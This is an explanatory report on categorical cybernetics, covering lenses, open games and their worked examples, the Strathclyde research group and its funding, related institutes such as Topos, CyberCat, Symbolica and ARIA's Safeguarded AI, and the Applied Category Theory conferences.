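# The institutions behind categorical cybernetics, how they are funded and how they relate to AI safety

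## What categorical cybernetics is and which organisations work on it

Categorical cybernetics is a branch of applied mathematics that studies systems which act and receive feedback, such as a neural network in training, a player in a game or a controller that steers a machine. It describes them with category theory, the mathematics of objects, the maps between them and how those maps compose. The CyberCat Institute, a nonprofit that works on the subject, places it within applied category theory, the wider effort to use category theory outside pure mathematics. The name "categorical cybernetics" dates from 2019. Matteo Capucci, Bruno Gavranović, Jules Hedges and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel, all then at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, wrote the founding paper, *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021).

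Six organisations do much of this work or pay for it. The Strathclyde group produced the founding paper, and the yearly Applied Category Theory conferences bring its members together with mathematicians from elsewhere. The Topos Institute, in Berkeley and Oxford, and the CyberCat Institute are nonprofit research bodies. Symbolica is a venture-funded company. Safeguarded AI is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in the UK. It ties this kind of mathematics most directly to AI safety, because it aims to obtain mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. The six share some people and methods but study different things, and readers need a little of the mathematics to tell them apart.

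### Categories, maps and composition

A category consists of objects and maps. Each map has a start object and an end object, and two maps compose into a third whenever the first ends where the second starts. Composing three maps in a row must give the same result however they are grouped, and every object must have an identity map, which changes nothing when composed with another map.

The objects in a category need not be sets of numbers, and the maps need not be formulas. In the Topos Institute's *Categorical systems theory* (2021), the mathematician David Jaz Myers compares a category with a vector space. Anything can be a vector if it can be added and scaled, and anything can be a map if it can be composed. He uses a school example to show why a map's fixed start and end matter. The function 1/(1 − x²) accepts every real number except 1 and −1. Applying it to the output of a constant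 function that always returns 1 gives 1/0, which is undefined. A category does not allow this composition, because the first function starts from the real numbers without 1 and −1, while the constant function ends at the set of all real numbers.

An electrical circuit can also be a map. A circuit with three loose wires on the left and two on the right is a map from "three wires" to "two wires", and any circuit with two loose wires on the left can be plugged into its right side. Myers then adds the functor, which translates the maps of one category into maps of another and respects composition. For circuits, a functor can send each wiring diagram to the relation it imposes between potentials and currents at the loose ends. Translating two circuits and composing the results gives the same answer as plugging them together first and translating the whole. Mathematicians in this field call such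 a description compositional, meaning that the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and how they connect.

### Lenses, and a learner worked through with numbers

An ordinary map carries information one way. Feedback needs a second direction, and the field's basic device for that is the lens. Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses*, define a lens from A to B as two maps:

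- a forward map *f*, which takes an input in A to an output in B;
- a backward map *f\**, which takes the original input together with feedback on the output, and returns feedback on the input.

The feedback has its own objects, A′ and B′, because a correction to a number is a different kind of thing from the number.

A lens *f* from A to B can be chained with a lens *g* from B to C. The forward pass runs *f* on the input *a* and then *g* on the result. The backward pass starts with feedback *c′* on the final output. The backward map *g\** turns *c′* into feedback on the middle value *f*(*a*), and the backward map *f\** turns that into feedback on *a*, which is *f\**(*a*, *g\**(*f*(*a*), *c′*)).

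A parametrised lens has an extra input P, such as the weights of a neural network. Its forward map has the form P × A → B. Its backward map has the form P × A × B′ → P′ × A′, so it returns feedback on both the parameter and the input.

A simple learner multiplies its input x by its parameter p. With p = 2 and x = 3, it outputs 6. If the right answer is 7 and the loss is half the squared difference, the loss is 0.5. The slope of this loss with respect to the prediction is prediction minus target, 6 − 7 = −1. (The formula in Cruttwell and colleagues' example has the slopes for target and prediction in swapped order.) The −1 is the feedback that enters the learner from the right. The backward map multiplies it by x to get the slope for the parameter, −1 × 3 = −3, and by p to get the slope for the input, −1 × 2 = −2.

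The slope for the parameter, −3, goes to the optimiser, the rule that updates the parameter. Capucci and colleagues express gradient descent itself as a lens on the parameter. Its forward map outputs the current value unchanged, and its backward map returns the old value minus the step size times the slope. With a step size of 0.1, the new parameter is 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 2.3, and the learner would now output 6.9 instead of 6. The slope for the input, −2, goes back to whatever supplied x.

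That last number, −2, makes it possible to chain learners. A second learner can supply x by multiplying its own input w = 1 by its own parameter q = 3. It receives the −2 as feedback on its output, just as the first learner received −1 from the loss. Its backward map gives a slope of −2 × 1 = −2 for q, so q moves to 3.2, and a slope of −2 × 3 = −6 for w, which is passed back to whatever supplied w. The second learner can update without access to the target or the loss, because all the feedback it requires comes through its connection with the first.

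After both updates, the pair outputs 1 × 3.2 × 2.3 = 7.36, a little past the target, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.065. The chaining rule guarantees that every part receives the correct slope, but not that the combined steps are the right size, because each learner calculates its own step as if the other were not changing.

For neural networks this procedure is backpropagation, the standard method, which uses the chain rule to compute how each weight affects the error. Engineers used it long before lenses were introduced. *Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017) defines a category whose maps are learners with update rules, and proves that gradient descent, with a fixed step size and a suitable error function, is a functor into it. Instead of a slope, these learners send back a "request" for a different input. In the example above the request would be 3 − (−2) = 5. The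 previous learner would treat 5 as its target, and half the squared error between 3 and 5 again has slope −2.

The abstraction is useful where ordinary slopes don't exist. Cruttwell and colleagues require only a category with an operation that behaves like taking a derivative. Boolean circuits, whose values are 0 and 1, have such an operation, so the same composition rule can train them, with exclusive-or as the error. Cruttwell and colleagues also wrote a Python library based on this approach and trained an image classifier on handwritten digits. Its accuracy was on par with that of an equivalent model in Keras, a mainstream toolkit. This comparison checks that the theory computes correctly, but it gives no reason to expect better networks.

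### Why controllers and players fit too

Planning also runs in two directions. *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2022) studies Markov decision processes, models in which an agent in some state picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. For a fixed policy, which is a rule that picks the action for each state, the forward map takes the present state to the next one. The backward map takes the present state and an estimate of all later payoff, discounts the estimate and adds the reward for the present step. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the estimate for the next state is 1 and the present step earns nothing. The present state then gets 0.9, and if the step before it also earned nothing, the previous state gets 0.81. Each further step in the chain brings the estimate closer to the policy's true value. This process is called value improvement,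 and it is half of the classical method for computing optimal control.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto's 2022 paper uses optics, a generalisation of lenses. In a lens, the backward map can use the original input again. In an optic, the forward map saves whatever the backward map will need, called the residual. Optics can also handle random systems, where forward steps are probabilities and feedback is an expected payoff. The two left the use of the full categorical cybernetics framework for later work. They applied it in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024), which fits several major families of reinforcement learning algorithms, including deep reinforcement learning, into parametrised optics.

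A player in a game has the same connections as a learner. The parameter is the player's strategy, the forward map turns a strategy and an observation into a move, and the payoff comes back. But a learner adjusts its weight slightly in response to feedback, whereas classical game theory assumes that a player compares all the available moves and chooses a best one. Capucci and colleagues therefore replace gradient descent with a selection relation, which specifies, for each choice and each way that choices could turn into outcomes, whether the player accepts the choice. For an ordinary maximiser, the relation holds when no other choice would have given a higher payoff.

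The comparison is limited because, as the founding paper acknowledges, parametrised optics by themselves contain no feedback mechanism. They describe how signals travel to and from the controller, but each application has to specify what the controller does with those signals, which is gradient descent in one case and selection in another.

### The name and the founding paper

In the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, Hedges says he proposed both the term and the field in a 2019 blog post, using "cybernetics" to mean the control theory of complex systems. By his account, the older cybernetics movement went through a hype cycle in the 1960s and 1970s, claimed too much and fell apart, which gave the word a bad reputation among academics. He wanted to revive it partly for its interdisciplinary habits and partly because it sounds good. Capucci (2023), in *A personal prospect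 of categorical cybernetics*, also credits Hedges with coining the term in 2019, after several years of work on compositional game theory. Hedges moved to Glasgow in 2020, the year Capucci started his doctorate there. Gavranović had been working on categorical machine learning in the same group since 2019.

The word "cybernetic" had no settled meaning at first. *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (Smithe, 2021), posted some months before the founding paper, defines a cybernetic system as a dynamical system that realises a generalised open game. An open game is a game with inputs and outputs that can be connected to others to make a larger game. Toby St. Clere Smithe, then at Oxford's Department of Experimental Psychology, was mainly interested in the brain. He proved that Bayesian updates, which revise beliefs in light of new evidence, compose the way optics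 do, and he offered this as an explanation of the two-way connections that anatomists observe in the cortex.

Capucci and three colleagues released their paper in May 2021, and it appeared in a proceedings series the following year, so later writers give either date. In the slides for the conference talk, *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics* (2021), they asked for a category of processes that depend on an outside parameter and send responses back to both the environment and whoever controls the parameter. To construct it, they combined two existing constructions, one that adds parameters to maps and one that makes maps bidirectional. The paper's central object is the resulting parametrised optic, which has the parametrised lens as a special case. They also reported a previously unknown relationship between selection functions and optics, and proposed a version of open games that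 they consider better than the usual one.

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates their argument for that improvement. Each of two players gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two players who each maximise their own payoff both defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If a single player makes both decisions and collects the sum, mutual cooperation yields 6, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so the player cooperates in both. The game is the same in both cases, and only the connection between decisions and decision-makers differs. The new framework allows that connection to be changed on its own. Earlier open games built an agent into each decision, which made a player with several decisions awkward to express.

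The same device describes a generative adversarial network, in which a generator network produces fake images while a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. Capucci and colleagues present their account as the first categorical one. Both networks receive feedback from the same score, but training adjusts the generator's parameters to lower it and the discriminator's to raise it. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for fake images and once for real ones. To treat the two copies as a single player, one copies the discriminator's parameters on the forward pass and adds up the corrections on the backward pass.

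The paper's only evidence is that known systems turn out to have a common form. For reasons of space it presents two classes of example, neural networks and games, and it predicts nothing new about how either will behave. In a footnote, the four authors write that agency belongs to the model of a system and not to the system itself, since the mathematics only arranges the same maps differently. So nobody could use the framework, as it stood in 2021, to examine a trained network and decide whether it is an agent.

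### Three strands

Hedges has since defined categorical cybernetics proper fairly narrowly. He writes that the CyberCat Institute concentrates on tools with a family resemblance to open games, all of which model processes where some information appears to flow backwards. *Introduction to categorical cybernetics* (2023), the Bayes Centre's notice for a talk he gave that year, gives as examples derivatives, Bayesian inverses, payoffs in games, values in control theory, updates of data and updates of state machines. All compose as optics do. This strand of work began at Strathclyde and continues there and at the CyberCat Institute.

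Categorical systems theory, the main line of research at the Topos Institute, has a broader subject. It studies any system with an interface, the exact set of points at which the system can touch its surroundings. Systems interact only through their interfaces, so an outsider can ignore what happens inside, and a guarantee about the interface holds whatever the system is connected to. The system doesn't need a goal or a reward. It can be an electrical circuit, or a model of an epidemic whose interface is the flow of people between towns. Myers describes two directions of work: finding the right notion of interface for more kinds of system, and inventing structures richer than plain categories to capture how interfaces behave. Sophie Libkind and Myers took the second direction furthest in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025), a general framework for building systems from parts.

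How the two strands relate is a research question. In *From categorical systems theory to categorical cybernetics*, Capucci (2022) treats systems theory as the general account of what systems are and what one can observe about them, and cybernetics as the case with control and interactive feedback. His systems theory has two kinds of arrow, one for processes and one for comparisons between interfaces, and he argues that a theory of cybernetic systems needs a third dimension. Capucci and Myers (2023) worked on that step in *Constructing triple categories of cybernetic processes*, where they described a cybernetic system as a plant, the thing under control, coupled to a controller. Starting from systems theory, Myers (2023) lists open games and Markov decision processes in *Doctrines of Dynamical Systems* among the systems his theory should cover, alongside circuits and models of chemical reactions.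 On both accounts a feedback system is a special kind of system, and most systems in the wider theory have no controller.

Categorical deep learning, the third strand, concerns only neural networks. It began with the conference version of Cruttwell and colleagues' lens paper, *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021), which treats the model, loss, learning rate and optimiser as parametrised lenses or changes to their parameters. The survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) still uses that construction to explain supervised learning. A 2024 position paper co-written by Gavranović gave the strand its current name and shifted attention from how networks learn to how to design their architecture. Gavranović also co-wrote the founding paper of categorical cybernetics, and both strands use lenses, but they are distinct because a theory of network architecture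 does not need players, payoffs or controllers.

The organisations' starting dates are not all clear-cut. The Strathclyde group existed before anyone there worked on cybernetics, and Capucci dates the start of that work to 2019 and 2020. The sixth Applied Category Theory conference met in Maryland in August 2023, so the first would have been in 2018 if it met once a year. According to the CyberCat Institute (2025), CyberCat began in 2022 as an informal network of researchers and became an incorporated nonprofit in 2024.

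| Organisation | Kind of body | Start | Place | Strand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strathclyde group | University research group | 2019–2020 for this work | Glasgow | Categorical cybernetics, some categorical deep learning |
| Applied Category Theory conferences | Yearly academic meeting | 2018 | Changes from year to year | All three, among other subjects |
| Topos Institute | Nonprofit research institute | Active by 2021 | Berkeley and Oxford | Categorical systems theory |
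| CyberCat Institute | Nonprofit research institute | Network 2022, incorporated 2024 | European Union | Categorical cybernetics |
| Symbolica | Venture-backed company | Public launch 2024 | United States | Categorical deep learning |
| Safeguarded AI | Funding programme of ARIA | 2024 | United Kingdom | Pays for categorical systems theory |

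## The research group at Strathclyde

Categorical cybernetics at Strathclyde grew out of research on programming languages. The Mathematically Structured Programming group began in the university's computer science department on 1 July 2008, according to the group's *People* page. Patricia Johann joined the university that month to help found the group, according to her grant application, the university's *Logical Relations for Program Verification*. Her co-founder Neil Ghani worked first on data types and later on games and machine learning, according to his entry in the university's *Mathematically Structured Programming Group*.

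The founders all worked on type theory. In a programming language based on type theory, a type can state a property, such as that a list is in ascending order, and any program of that type also serves as a proof of the property. Category theory gave the group a general way to study data types. An early project, UKRI's *Categorical Foundations for Indexed Programming*, concerned type systems that can express more than "this is a whole number" or "this is a character". (UKRI is UK Research and Innovation, the umbrella body for Britain's research councils.) A 2012 job advert, preserved in the Mathematically Structured Programming Group's *Older news*, asked for applicants with "a desire to discover beautiful mathematics of lasting value".

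The group took up game theory through visitors. Jules Hedges, who was working on a compositional treatment of game theory, spent five days with the group in August 2015 and returned the next year. The economist Viktor Winschel visited in October 2015. The group ran the first Open Games Workshop in July 2017, and in 2018 Ghani, Hedges, Winschel and the economist Philipp Zahn published *Compositional Game Theory*.

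The people who would turn this into categorical cybernetics arrived in 2019 and 2020. Bruno Gavranović started his doctorate in October 2019. Hedges joined the staff in September 2020, and Matteo Capucci, Eigil Rischel and André Videla started doctorates a month later. That autumn Ghani gave the newcomers weekly tutorials on open games and posted the recordings. "Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics", the founding paper, came out in May 2021, when Capucci, Gavranović, Hedges and Rischel had shared a department for about eight months.

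### What an open game is

An open game has two connections on its left and two on its right. On the left it receives an observation from a set X and returns feedback in a set S. On the right it sends out a move in a set Y and receives a payoff in a set R. Ghani, Hedges, Winschel and Zahn define what lies between these connections with four pieces:

- a set Σ of strategies;
- a play function P: Σ × X → Y, which turns a strategy and an observation into a move;
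- a feedback function C: Σ × X × R → S, which they call coplay and which works out what to pass back to the earlier part of the game;
- a best-response relation B, which takes an observation *x* and a function *k*: Y → R, and specifies which strategies are best responses to which.

For any one strategy, play and feedback together form a lens, but a lens has no counterpart to best response. The function *k* represents the rest of the game by giving the payoff that each possible move would bring, including moves the player does not make.

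Suppose a seller asks either 2 or 4 for an item that a buyer values at 5. The buyer sees the price, then buys or declines. The seller's strategy is a price. The buyer's strategy is a rule for whether to buy at each price, so there are four possible rules and eight combinations of strategies. The buyer's feedback function returns the price to the seller if the buyer's rule is to buy at that price, and 0 otherwise. This function supplies the seller's *k*, which is all that the seller's part of the game needs from the buyer.

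If the buyer accepts any price, then *k* gives 2 for a price of 2 and 4 for a price of 4, so the seller's best response is 4. At that price the buyer gains 5 − 4 = 1 by buying and nothing by declining, so accepting any price is a best response too. Neither side would gain by changing, so the combination is a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory.

Two more of the eight combinations pass the same test. In one, the buyer would accept 4 and refuse 2, and the seller asks 4. In the other, the buyer would accept 2 and refuse 4, so the seller asks 2. This last equilibrium depends on a threat the buyer would have no reason to carry out, since buying at 4 still brings a gain of 1. It still passes because the rule for composing open games checks the buyer's response only at the price the seller names. Economists often want a stricter solution, subgame perfect equilibrium, which checks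 the response at every price, but the basic definition doesn't provide it.

The 2018 paper proves that two open games, placed one after the other or side by side, always form another open game. It also shows that a range of standard games keep their Nash equilibria when rebuilt from open games. Economists could already find those equilibria, but this method lets them replace the buyer in a model without rewriting the seller.

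Most of the group's later papers on games extend what the parts can express. Ghani, Kupke, Lambert and Nordvall Forsberg (2019) added mixed strategies, in which players choose their moves at random with chosen probabilities, and showed that the resulting games still compose. *Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2023) also covers players who do not know exactly which game they are in. Capucci and three Strathclyde colleagues (2021) translated extensive form games, which economists draw as trees of successive moves, into open games. This required adding an explicit notion of a player, which the 2018 definition lacks. *A category theoretic approach to approximate game theory* (Ghani, 2025) considers players who settle for a nearly optimal choice because finding the exact optimum may be too hard.

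### From players to learners

Hedges linked open games to machine learning in *From open learners to open games* (2019), a short note that compares them with the learners that Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras had defined two years earlier. A learner's parameters correspond to a game's strategies, its prediction function to play, and the request it sends back to feedback. Hedges proved that a functor turns every learner into an open game. Each parameter belongs to a separate player, and the best response to a weight is the weight that one step of gradient descent would produce, so a network that training no longer changes is an equilibrium.

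The translation uses "best response" loosely, since one small step downhill is not the best available choice. To deal with this, the group separated the parts of an open game. *Compositional Game Theory, compositionally* (2020), by Robert Atkey, Gavranović, Ghani and three others, rebuilt the open game in layers, adding strategies and equilibria to a plain two-way process. As a result, each variant of open games no longer needs its own long proof that its games compose. The founding paper of 2021 completed this separation by treating both strategies and weights as parameters.

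Gavranović and Ghani also co-wrote the 2021 paper on gradient-based learning, which applied parametrised lenses to neural networks. Gavranović's thesis, *Fundamental components of deep learning* (2023), extends that work into a single framework for backpropagation, network architectures, optimisers and supervised learning. He replaces ordinary optics with a more general kind, weighted optics, and chooses his definitions so that programmers can implement them directly in a language with a rich enough type system. That requirement comes from the type theory research around him in Glasgow.

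Hedges and a doctoral student, Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto, worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. On the website of the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics, the legal name of the CyberCat Institute, they explain a construction called the RL lens, using Q-learning as an example. Q-learning keeps a table that scores each action in each state. Suppose an action has a score of 0.5, and the agent takes it, earns a reward of 1 and reaches a state where the best action has a score of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new estimate of the action's value is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score moves a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 2.8, so it becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.73.

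The lens's forward map passes the current table to the agent, which uses it to pick an action. The backward map takes the old table and the observed step and returns the corrected table. Other algorithms have the same structure but use different feedback. Some update at the end of an episode, and others calculate from a complete model of the environment. Rodríguez Sakamoto defended his thesis, *Categorical Models in Control Theory and Reinforcement Learning*, in July 2025. It covers the same two subjects as his papers with Hedges. The work offers no evidence that agents built this way would learn faster.

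Two other doctoral projects concern probability. Dylan Braithwaite, another of Hedges's students, wrote *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference* (2023) with Hedges and Toby St. Clere Smithe. The paper is about how to update beliefs about a complicated process by updating beliefs about its parts. Rischel defended *Markov Fibrations* in November 2025.

### Who paid for it

The project funding behind the first theory of open games went to Oxford. UKRI's *A compositional approach to game-theoretic economic modelling* describes a project led from Oxford's computer science department. The project's publications include *Compositional Game Theory*. The applicants planned to use smart energy grids as a test case throughout. They hoped eventually to model a whole national energy market and predict the effects of policy. The recorded outcomes are more modest: theory papers, a company that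 models blockchain markets and the nonprofit CyberCat Institute.

The *Grants* page of Strathclyde's Mathematically Structured Programming Group lists projects from 2009 to 2027, and none of their titles mentions games or cybernetics. Seven entries have reference numbers from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder of this kind of research in the UK. These seven projects started between 2009 and 2016 and concern type theory, data types and related logic. The cybernetics work depended on studentships, Hedges's post as a Chancellor's Fellow and the time of staff whose grants were for other subjects.

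| Award | Years | Funder | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral Training Partnership studentship | 2019–2024 | EPSRC, through the university | Gavranović, under Ghani |
| Trusted Systems | 2019–2024 | National Physical Laboratory | Ghani, McBride, Nordvall Forsberg |
| Industrial CASE studentship | 2021–2026 | EPSRC and the National Physical Laboratory | Braithwaite, under Hedges |
| Compositional free energy studentship | 2024–2027 | Verses, a company | Hedges as lead |
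| Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML | 2024–2025 | ARIA | Atkey, with Capucci and two others |

The University of Strathclyde's staff profiles, *Professor Neil Ghani* and *Dr Jules Hedges*, list the studentships. EPSRC funded Gavranović's through a block grant that it awards to the university every year, according to UKRI's *DTP 2018-19 University of Strathclyde*. EPSRC therefore paid for a thesis on categorical deep learning without having to judge a proposal on the subject.

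The group's own grant list gives no amounts, but the University of Strathclyde's *Industrial CASE Account* lists £14,501 from EPSRC for Braithwaite's studentship from October 2021 to October 2026. That sum could not support a student for five years, so it must be only part of the cost. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, contributed separately.

The laboratory was also the largest partner on the grant list outside the research councils. NPL describes Ghani, then head of the department, as the leader of jointly funded research on trust in data, which is not closely related to games. Other partners, such as Microsoft Research and Cambridge Quantum Computing, funded or took part in work on programming languages and data. No defence funder is listed. The ARIA award, part of Safeguarded AI, is the only listed grant that connects anyone who wrote the founding paper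 to AI safety.

### Short funding and a small audience

Members of the group have described the effect of insecure funding in their job adverts. In August 2011 Ghani advertised a possible six-month postdoctoral post, in which the successful candidate would write a grant application to pay for the following three years. In 2013 the group advertised for a lecturer able to win grants, because it could carry out its plans only if it showed that it could fund fellowships and research assistants.

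Restrictions on doctoral funding also seriously limit recruitment in a subject with so few specialists. In 2012 Ghani could offer full funding only to students from the European Union. The pool of eligible students has shrunk further since the UK left the EU. *Funded PhD positions at the University of Strathclyde* (Nordvall Forsberg, 2025) offered several fully funded places to UK students, but the money would not cover the fees of students from abroad.

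The Oxford project's applicants acknowledged that their methods came from proof theory and programming language theory, which economists do not know. They proposed to hide the mathematics behind string diagrams, pictures of boxes and wires that have an exact mathematical meaning. Working across disciplines was also difficult for Hedges, who wrote on the institute's website, after years in a programming languages group, that a project to design a language for two-way programs had made it necessary to go slowly and "actually learn some programming language theory".

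The group's choice of venues suggests that its readers are mostly other category theorists. Five of the papers on games and cybernetics in the profiles of Ghani and Hedges appeared at Applied Category Theory conferences. *Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges, Tan and Zahn, 2023) is an exception. It appeared in *PLoS ONE*, a general science journal, and argues that social scientists could use compositional games to design and compare real institutions.

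### Who left and who stayed

The group hosted the fifth Applied Category Theory conference in July 2022, according to the Mathematically Structured Programming Group's *Recent MSP publications* page, and ran the second meeting of a British network on category theory in December 2023. Work on open games led to the Open Game Engine, software that the CyberCat Institute now develops.

By December 2025 most of the people who had built categorical cybernetics in Glasgow were on the group's alumni list, including Ghani, Hedges, Gavranović, Rischel and Rodríguez Sakamoto. Hedges co-founded the CyberCat Institute, and Ghani and Gavranović have links to Symbolica. Four people wrote the founding paper, and only one of them, Capucci, was still listed as a member, as a doctoral student. Braithwaite and Fiona Blackett were also still there as students of Hedges, who had left the staff. In March 2026 the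 University of Strathclyde still named Hedges as principal investigator of Braithwaite's studentship.

Some cooperation continues. Ghani published a paper on tree-shaped data with Nordvall Forsberg and a current student in July 2026. But the group's recent appointments have been in other subjects. Vikraman Choudhury, who works on category theory and the meaning of programs, arrived in December 2025, and Axel Ljungström, a specialist in homotopy type theory, became a lecturer in September 2026. McBride, Atkey, Nordvall Forsberg and the logician Clemens Kupke remained from the earlier staff. In November 2026 the Mathematically Structured Programming Group described its research under three headings (functional programming and type theory, logic, and category theory) and did not mention games or cybernetics.

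## The Applied Category Theory conferences

Many of the Strathclyde group's papers on games and cybernetics appeared at the yearly International Conference on Applied Category Theory (ACT). The series began in Leiden in 2018. According to the ACT 2026 organisers, it then went to Oxford, MIT, Cambridge, Strathclyde, Maryland, Oxford again and the University of Florida, and the ninth meeting is scheduled for 6 to 10 July 2026 in Tallinn.

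A different university organises the meeting each year. A steering committee looks for hosts and settles the overall shape of the meetings, and in June 2026 it was already planning the one for 2028. Its six members are John Baez, Bob Coecke, Michael Johnson, Simona Paoli, Dorette Pronk and David Spivak. A separate programme committee, which two chairs recruit for each meeting, reviews the papers. For the Florida meeting, the chairs invited 51 people and 39 accepted (ACT 2025, 2025). Only two of the 39 had served the year before. The 2026 committee, which Baez (2025) announced in *Applied Category Theory 2026*, was larger still.

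### Papers, talks and proceedings

Authors can submit a full paper or only propose a talk. Under ACT 2026's *Call for Papers*, a paper has up to 12 pages, excluding the bibliography, and reviewers decide both whether it gets a talk and whether it is published in the proceedings. A talk proposal is an abstract of one or two pages, often about work that has appeared elsewhere. Software demonstrations also need only a short abstract. In 2026 the chairs added a track for teaching and communication. Reviewing is single-blind, so the reviewers know who wrote a submission but the authors don't know who reviewed it.

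Hadzihasanovic and Lemay, who chaired the 2025 programme committee, describe its review procedure in *Proceedings Eighth International Conference on Applied Category Theory* (2026). Three members reviewed each submission and then had to agree on it. Accepted papers could be expanded to 14 pages for the proceedings, which came out in March 2026 as a volume of *Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science* (EPTCS).

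The committee received 17 papers and 33 abstracts for the 2025 meeting. It accepted seven papers and 25 talks and demonstrations, and some of the talks had been submitted as papers. Submissions had fallen from about 80 in 2023 to about 70 in 2024 and 50 in 2025. The chairs had expected a weak year for exceptional reasons, but they also told the community meeting that there was a downward trend. Submissions appear to have recovered in 2026, when the committee accepted 57 entries, more than the total submitted in 2025.

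### The Adjoint School

Before each conference, students work on research problems at the Adjoint School, which Dauz (2025) describes in *Adjoint School 2026*. Groups of four or five work online with a mentor and a few teaching assistants from February to June. Each group reads two assigned papers and presents them to the rest of the school. The groups then meet in person for a research week just before the conference. They write up their work as a post on *The n-Category Café*, a mathematics blog where Baez and Leinster are regulars, and give a talk at the conference. The school accepts undergraduates, doctoral students, postdocs and people outside universities.

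In 2025 there were 100 applications for 16 places. The four projects that year were on graph homotopy, quantum computing, numerical analysis and reinforcement learning, the last of which was close to categorical cybernetics. Supporters included the cloud company AWS and the Topos Institute.

The school brings in many of the field's new researchers. Baez (2024) writes in *Adjoint School 2025* that many of the applied category theorists he knows got their start there. But he is an organiser recommending his own series, and nobody has published figures on what former students went on to do. The Topos Institute also trains early-career researchers through its *Summer Research Associate Program*.

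### How much of the programme is about cybernetics

The accepted lists make it possible to estimate the share of categorical cybernetics and its neighbours. An entry counts if its title or abstract makes one of the following its subject:

- lenses or similar two-way maps;
- machine learning;
- games in the economist's sense;
- the control of a system;
- an agent that acts on what it observes.

A passing mention of an application is not enough for an entry to count, and neither is the "control" of a quantum circuit, where one bit switches an operation on another bit on or off. Four of the 2026 entries have no abstract on the website or carry the abstract of a different entry, so those are classified by title. The organisers published only titles for 2025.

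By this rule, ten of the 57 entries in ACT 2026's *Accepted papers and talks* count, or 18 percent. Including work that only touches on these subjects, such as a study of belief propagation (an inference method common in machine learning), raises the total to 14, or 25 percent.

| List | Entries | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted for 2026 | 57 | 10 | 14 |
| Proceedings papers, 2026 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
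| All accepted for 2025 (titles only) | 32 | 1 | 5 |
| Proceedings papers, 2025 (titles only) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The number of proceedings papers for 2026 comes from an independent summary, wal.sh's *ACT 2026* (2026). It dates from early July and has 56 entries, omitting two from the June list, including the one on games, and adding one. Its headings give a similar picture of the programme, with ten entries under quantum theory and related topics, four under lenses and polynomial functors (a kind of object whose maps are lenses), and four under control, dynamics and agents.

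Hedges, Gavranović and Capucci, who co-wrote the founding paper of categorical cybernetics, contributed to five of the ten entries. Hedges wrote two with Dylan Braithwaite and Zanzi Mihejevs, both about languages for programming with lenses, and one of these demonstrated a working compiler, Polylang. Gavranović demonstrated TensorType, a system that checks the shapes of a neural network's data before the program runs. Capucci co-wrote the other two, both about control.

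The only one of the ten in the proceedings is by Capucci and Myers, and is about assume-guarantee reasoning, which engineers use to prove that a large system is safe by checking its parts separately. Suppose two quantities x and y must both stay between −1 and 1, where x changes at the rate −x + y/2 and y changes at the rate −y + x/2. Assume that y stays in its range. If x reaches 1, its rate of change is at most −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so x decreases. This guarantees that x stays in range as long as y does. The same calculation guarantees that y stays in range as long as x does. Together, the two guarantees prove that if both start in range, neither can leave.

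Myers and Capucci treat each part as a lens and show how such certificates combine when the parts are wired together. The result covers Markov decision processes and systems of differential equations. In the other control paper, Capucci, Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues consider a controller that must keep itself and a partly hidden environment in a good state. They had shown earlier that, under mild conditions, each internal state of a successful controller can be matched with a set of states the environment might be in, which they interpret as the controller's beliefs. The new paper gives a more general reason for this.

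The rest of the ten have less in common with categorical cybernetics proper. Peter Streufert's category of extensive form games, for example, doesn't rely on open games or lenses. Lenses are the subject or the main tool of only three entries, about 5 percent of the programme.

The proceedings contain even less categorical cybernetics. Of the 19 papers published over two years, only the one by Myers and Capucci is on the subject. Eigil Rischel, the fourth author of the founding paper, published in the 2025 volume, but on convex duality, a topic in optimisation. Categorical cybernetics therefore appears regularly at the meeting, but mostly in talks and demonstrations, which reviewers accept based on a page or two of text.

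### Who pays

Hosts raise the money for each meeting themselves, and the cost to participants has gone up. Hedges, who helped organise the 2022 meeting at Strathclyde, remembers a total budget of about $11,000, most of which paid for doctoral students' travel. The university provided rooms for free, participants bought their own lunch and the fee was £20. He gave these figures in *ACT 2026* (Baez, 2025), a discussion on the Category Theory Zulip server, an online forum used by many people in the field.

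In 2025 the organisers decided to provide lunch, partly so that people would keep talking to each other. According to ACT 2025's *8th International Conference on Applied Category Theory*, students paid $140, academics $300 and people from industry $700, with some help for students if funds allowed. The University of Florida's Department of Mechanical and Aerospace Engineering and Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, sponsored the conference.

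The Department of Software Science at Tallinn University of Technology is the local organiser for 2026, and the City of Tallinn supports the meeting, according to *9th International Conference on Applied Category Theory (ACT) 2026*. Pawel Sobocinski, who led the local team, expected expenses of about €62,000, including €6,600 for rooms. He expected about 110 participants but only about 80 paying ones, since the Adjoint School's students and tutors attend free. Without outside money, each paying participant would have had to cover about €775. He hoped for a €30,000 donation, which would reduce that to €400. About €3,000 was also available to help people who could not otherwise come.

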